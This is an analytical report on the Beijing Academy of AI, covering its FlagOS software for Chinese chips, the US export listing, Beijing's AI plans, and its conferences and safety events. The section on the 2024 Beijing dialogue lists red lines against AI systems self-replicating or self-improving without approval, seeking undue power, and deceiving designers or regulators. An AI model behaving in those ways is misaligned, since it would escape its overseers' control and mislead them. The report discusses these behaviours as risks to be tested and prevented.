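A large model runs a long series of basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each make of chip needs its own code for each operation. Most developers write for Nvidia's chips first, and moving a model to a Chinese chip can mean rewriting and retuning much of that code. If a model used 200 operations and a city had six makes of chip, engineers would have to write 1,200 pieces of code.

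FlagOS cuts this down with a shared software layer. Engineers write each operation once, in a common programming language, and a compiler for each make of chip translates it into instructions for that chip. In the example, they would write 200 operations and maintain six compilers. Other parts of FlagOS handle training across many chips and communication between them. But code that works on every make of chip often runs more slowly than code that an expert has tuned for one.

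By March 2026 BAAI and its partners had used FlagOS to train models from start to finish on chips from six Chinese makers, including Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, according to Huanqiu's *智源研究院携众智 FlagOS 亮相中关村论坛* (2026). The six do not include Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. In one test, BAAI and its partners trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a cluster of about a thousand Hygon chips. For certain language models, the results closely matched those from mainstream foreign hardware. That is good evidence that the software works, but a developer choosing chips would also want to know how long the training took and what it cost.

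The city had wanted software like FlagOS for years. The draft of the 2023–2025 Plan called for model developers to try domestic chips or adopt them on a large scale, and for Chinese software and chips to work together. The final plan kept both goals, as Beijing Business Today's *北京将推动国产人工智能芯片突破* (2023) reported. The city later consulted on the Beijing Municipal Government's *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*, draft measures for the science park area in Haidian. The draft would let companies that used domestic computing power recover up to half the cost, normally to a limit of 20 million yuan a year. Such a subsidy makes Chinese chips cheaper to use but doesn't reduce the work of rewriting software for them, as FlagOS does. The draft also offers support for platforms that test models and check whether software and chips work together, and FlagEval and FlagOS would both be natural candidates.

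### The US Entity List

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it goods and technology covered by US export rules. The department cited the development of large AI models and advanced computing chips for military purposes. BAAI called the decision baseless and asked the department to withdraw it.

The listing made American hardware harder for BAAI to obtain, but how much this hurt BAAI in practice is not public. BAAI continued its open-source work, since export rules mostly do not restrict freely published code. It launched FlagOS 1.5 later that year and signed the PanEval agreement a year after the listing. Beijing was already interested in domestic chips before the listing, as the 2023 draft shows, and Heide linked the city's worries about computing power to earlier American export controls. The listing gave BAAI its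 own reason to want FlagOS to succeed.

### How the city took up FlagOS

The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform, the city's planning department, supported the launch of FlagOS 1.5, according to the Digital China Summit (2025). In January 2026 its head presented a two-year AI plan with nine programmes of work. The city wanted its core AI industry to pass 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026). The industry had reached an estimated 450 billion yuan in 2025, well above the 2023 target. The plan included a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips and work to improve FlagOS's performance, according to Pan Pengdan of the China Information Association, quoted in China City News (Wang, 2026).

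The digital economy plan for 2026–2030 gives firmer evidence because it mentions FlagOS, though not BAAI. Under the heading of technological self-reliance, the city promises to deepen the open-source community around FlagOS. The Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市“十五五”时期现代化产业体系发展规划*, the matching plan for industry, mentions neither BAAI nor FlagOS, although it also promises standards for AI safety and ethics.

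In September 2026 the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission published a list of 45 projects it proposed to fund under a "FlagOS acceleration plan" (*2026年度“中央引导地方”及“新一代信息通信技术创新”专项众智FlagOS加速计划方向拟立项课题公示清单*). Companies lead 16 of them, and universities and research institutes lead 29. All 16 company projects have FlagOS in their titles. Five use FlagOS-Robo, a version for robots, and five develop AI agents, including a "digital employee" for government offices. ModelBest, a company with roots in BAAI's early work, would receive city money to adapt its MiniCPM models to run on BAAI's software.

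The academic projects are more varied. Only five of the 29 titles mention FlagOS. Many of the others deal with compilers or Chinese chips and clearly belong in the programme, but some are about sleep, animal behaviour or decoding human thought from brain signals. Those teams may run their models on FlagOS, or the commission may have used the programme to pay for AI research more broadly.

BAAI does not lead any of the 45 projects. But the list shows that in 2026 the department that had launched BAAI in 2018 was choosing projects for other organisations around a tool that BAAI leads. The list covers proposed projects and gives no sums, so it does not show how much the city spent or whether the software worked well for its users.

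## How did BAAI's safety work and conferences serve the city?

BAAI has held a research conference in Beijing every year since 2019, in line with the Zhiyuan Action Plan's aim of hosting international AI summits. In March 2024 it also helped bring leading scientists to the city to propose limits on dangerous AI. These events brought together people who worry about AI and senior officials, and let the city advertise itself to researchers and companies.

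### The first BAAI Conference

The first conference opened on 31 October 2019 and lasted two days. About 1,500 people attended, including more than 100 leading experts from seven countries. Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, and Yin Yong, a vice mayor of Beijing, gave speeches. The science commission, the economy and IT bureau, and the governments of Haidian and Chaoyang districts sent senior officials.

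Huanqiu said the conference would become an "academic calling card" (学术名片) for AI in Beijing and China and extend the city's influence abroad. Yin's speech, as reported in the same article, fits that description. He hoped BAAI would attract top scientists and produce original results of international importance, but he talked at greater length about doing business in Beijing. The World Bank had just ranked China 31st in the world for ease of doing business, and Yin estimated that Beijing alone would have ranked about 28th. He said the city's complaints hotline now took calls from companies too. He also invited foreign universities and firms to come and work in the city, and none of his reported remarks concern safety.

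The conference also served the city by giving Baidu, JD, Megvii and the chipmaker Cambricon a place to show their products. BAAI helped the city's hospital authority hold the final of a medical AI contest, with ten projects chosen from the 85 that 22 city hospitals had entered.

One of the conference's nine specialist forums dealt with AI ethics, safety and governance. Speakers at the conference included Wendell Wallach, who ran a bioethics centre at Yale, and Danit Gal, who has written about the Beijing AI Principles. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's dean, presented the Principles as a "Beijing plan" for the healthy development of AI. He also said BAAI wanted to make Beijing a world source of AI theory, talent and "development policy", so BAAI was open about wanting to influence policy within its first year.

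Li Meng discussed the dangers of advanced AI mainly to calm people down. He said some people underrated AI because they assumed its future would look like its present, while others feared it because they wrongly expected "strong AI" to arrive soon. Li thought strong AI was still far off, though he wanted attention to AI's effects on ethics, law and society. Five months earlier, BAAI's Principles had recommended research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

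### The safety and alignment forum of June 2023

The mood had changed by the fifth conference, on 9 and 10 June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Another vice mayor, Yu Yingjie, and another vice minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the opening. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) noted a particular focus on AI risks and ethics, and listed speakers from DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Synced (2023) counted four Turing Award winners on the programme, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently begun warning about AI, and Yann LeCun, who thought such warnings were exaggerated.

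BAAI devoted the second morning of its 2023 conference to a forum on "AI Security and Alignment". (The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security.) The broker LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) advertised the forum as featuring the first speech to a Chinese audience by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed by a dialogue between the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, and a closing talk by Hinton.

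Altman, speaking by video link, said that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher" and that China should play a key role in designing safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports that Russell worried most about seemingly unrestrained competition between technology companies.

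The state press took up these warnings. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023) opens with the view that AI systems must be safe, controllable and aligned with human intentions and values, then reports Altman's prediction that AGI would surpass human expertise in almost every field within ten years. Global Times reported calls for an international legal framework, along with a complaint that American "decoupling" from Chinese technology could make it harder to agree on one. BAAI therefore helped get arguments about AI alignment into official newspapers.

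The forum came too late to explain the city's interest in alignment. The city had issued its 2023 AGI Measures ten days before the conference opened, and its policies already included the "intent alignment" that Heide noted. BAAI's researchers could still have raised alignment with city officials earlier and in private.

### The Beijing dialogue and its red lines

On 10 and 11 March 2024, BAAI was the local partner for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yao, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin had started the series in Britain the previous October. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the March meeting. FAR.AI announced the results in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

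On the first day the participants agreed on five "red lines", things that no AI system should be able to do or should ever do. The text is in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Replication and improvement:** AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
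- **Power seeking:** they should not act to increase their own power and influence "unduly".
- **Weapons:** they should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** they should not be able to carry out, on their own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- **Deception:** they should not be able to mislead their designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able they are to cross the other four lines.

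A model capable of robbing a bank by hacking its network would cross the line on cyberattacks even if it had never tried, so testers can look for that ability before release. The line on power seeking covers what a system actually does, and it is hard to test whether a system has gained power "unduly". An AI agent that rents extra servers to finish a job sooner has gained a little power, and the signatories did not say when this becomes undue. They did recognise the general difficulty of testing, and called for tests for each line before there was a serious risk of a system crossing it.

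They also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Access to world markets would depend on whether a country's rules passed an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

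Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, signed the statement, as did Huang, who was now chairman, and Wang Zhongyuan, its director. Other signatories included Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, who had chaired the committee behind the national principles of 2019, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, marks 25 people as signatories and lists none of them as a city official. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counted 24 in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*. It considered the signatures of Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance notable because neither had expressed major concern about advanced AI before, but pointed out that the statement did not commit their companies to anything. The statement did not commit BAAI to anything either.

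Later that month, Zhang Hongjiang himself proposed a lower figure, saying that at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research spending should go to safety and security. He said makers of nuclear plant equipment spent 95 per cent of their research costs on safety. He also wanted every future model to pass a safety certification. In September 2026, Zhang, by then an investor at Source Code Capital, was still warning that global investment in keeping AI under control was far from adequate, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*.

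On the second day of the dialogue, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to the organisers' announcement, the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". This is the most direct evidence that safety proposals reached people in government through a BAAI event, but it comes from the organisers themselves. They did not name the officials or specify whether any worked for the city, and they reported no promise to act.

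### The later conferences and BAAI's own research

BAAI kept safety on its annual conference programme after 2023, but its own announcements there were about models. In 2024 it described how it expected large models to develop, and in June 2025 it launched WuJie, a family of models for robots, brain science and simulating the physical world. Bengio, who had signed the red lines, warned in a talk at the 2025 conference about AI agents that people could no longer control.

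The eighth conference opened on 12 June 2026. More than 10,000 people attended in person, nearly seven times as many as in 2019. The best-known speaker on security was Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of modern cryptography. Liu (2026), *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, reports that Diffie said AI could improve the testing of cryptographic systems. It also reports that he was optimistic about relations between people and machines in a conversation with Li Chaozhuo, an AI security researcher at BAAI. The parts of his talk that the article covers are more optimistic than the warnings of 2023.

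The conference also had sessions on "AI self-evolution", and Wang sat on a panel about AI systems that improve themselves. The panel agreed that such systems might speed up further advances, according to BAAI's press release, which Barchart (2026) carried. Two years earlier, Wang had signed a red line against self-improvement without human approval. The two positions are compatible if people approve and take part in each improvement, but BAAI's summary of the discussion doesn't mention this condition.

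The press release also gives a rough idea of how small safety research is compared with BAAI's other work. BAAI had released more than 200 open models, which had been downloaded over a billion times. Its highlights of the past year were a multimodal model described in *Nature*, a brain-science model built with Tsinghua and described in *Science*, AI agents, and software for chips. The release lists AI safety as a conference topic, but not among BAAI's research results. Li's post shows that BAAI does have people working on safety, and a press release doesn't cover all of an institute's research. Still, BAAI evidently did not expect safety work to impress its audience as much as a new model. The city's accounts do not show how much public money BAAI's safety work receives.

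Zeng, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles that BAAI published, now works on safety mainly outside BAAI. Since 2024 he has led the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a separate institute in the city. Both institutes belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 to represent Chinese AI safety research abroad, in place of a single national institute like Britain's.

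### The Zhongguancun Forum

BAAI runs the BAAI Conference itself, so the Zhongguancun Forum, a yearly technology gathering named after the technology district in Haidian, is a better guide to what the city wants to show the world. City officials use the forum to announce business deals and policies, such as the 2023 AGI Measures. In 2019 the announcements included reforms concerning AI and nine projects in fields such as AI chips and network security, according to China Daily's *Policies and projects released during 2019 Zhongguancun Forum* (2019).

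BAAI contributed mainly its FlagOS software to the forum's AI day on 27 March 2026. The organisers announced version 2.0 at the main session, which was about open-source AI. They also inaugurated a Beijing AI association and an open-source alliance. The six parallel sessions covered subjects such as investment and artificial general intelligence, and 300 young developers competed in a programming contest. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026) mentions neither BAAI nor any session on safety. The notice is short and may omit some sessions, but the city used it to publicise BAAI's software and none of its safety work.

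### Did the events inform officials or promote the city?

National officials began to speak more seriously about AI risk. In 2019 Li Meng, a vice minister, told BAAI's audience that fear of strong AI was premature. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister in the same ministry, spoke at the 2023 conference and then represented China at the British AI Safety Summit that November. In a speech on 24 March 2024, two weeks after the Beijing dialogue, he said that AI might exceed human ability in some areas and threaten humanity's common interests. However, Concordia AI found no new official position in the speech. The release of ChatGPT and the British summit also came between the 2019 and 2024 remarks, and either could have changed the ministry's tone without BAAI's help.

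Premier Li Qiang had already called human control over AI a "red line" at Davos in January 2024, two months before the scientists met in Beijing, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*. Later that year a national standards body issued China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, which has substantial material on the risks of the most advanced AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. In January 2025 a draft list of possible standards covered loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The scientists had discussed both dangers in Beijing, but researchers and governments in many countries were working on them by then. All of these steps were national. The city's closest equivalent is probably its AI+ plan of 2024, which does not mention BAAI.

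There is better evidence that the events promoted Beijing, including what a vice mayor said at the first conference and what the city chose to advertise at its own forum. Even the 2024 statement advertised the city in its Chinese title, which means "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", though the English title leaves Beijing out.

Promotion and safety were largely compatible. Hinton, Russell and Altman came to the 2023 conference to talk about risk, and their presence made it more prestigious. The city could have held a trade fair without them, which suggests it wanted more than promotion.

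Shanghai is also a strong rival to Beijing for this kind of prestige. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls Shanghai's World AI Conference the country's flagship AI event, and Premier Li opened it in July 2025. The scientists' dialogue met in Shanghai the same week, with two Shanghai institutes as partners, and the participants again took their proposals to senior Chinese officials. BAAI had given the scientists a way to reach officials in 2024, but within sixteen months they had found another. The fifth dialogue was in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).
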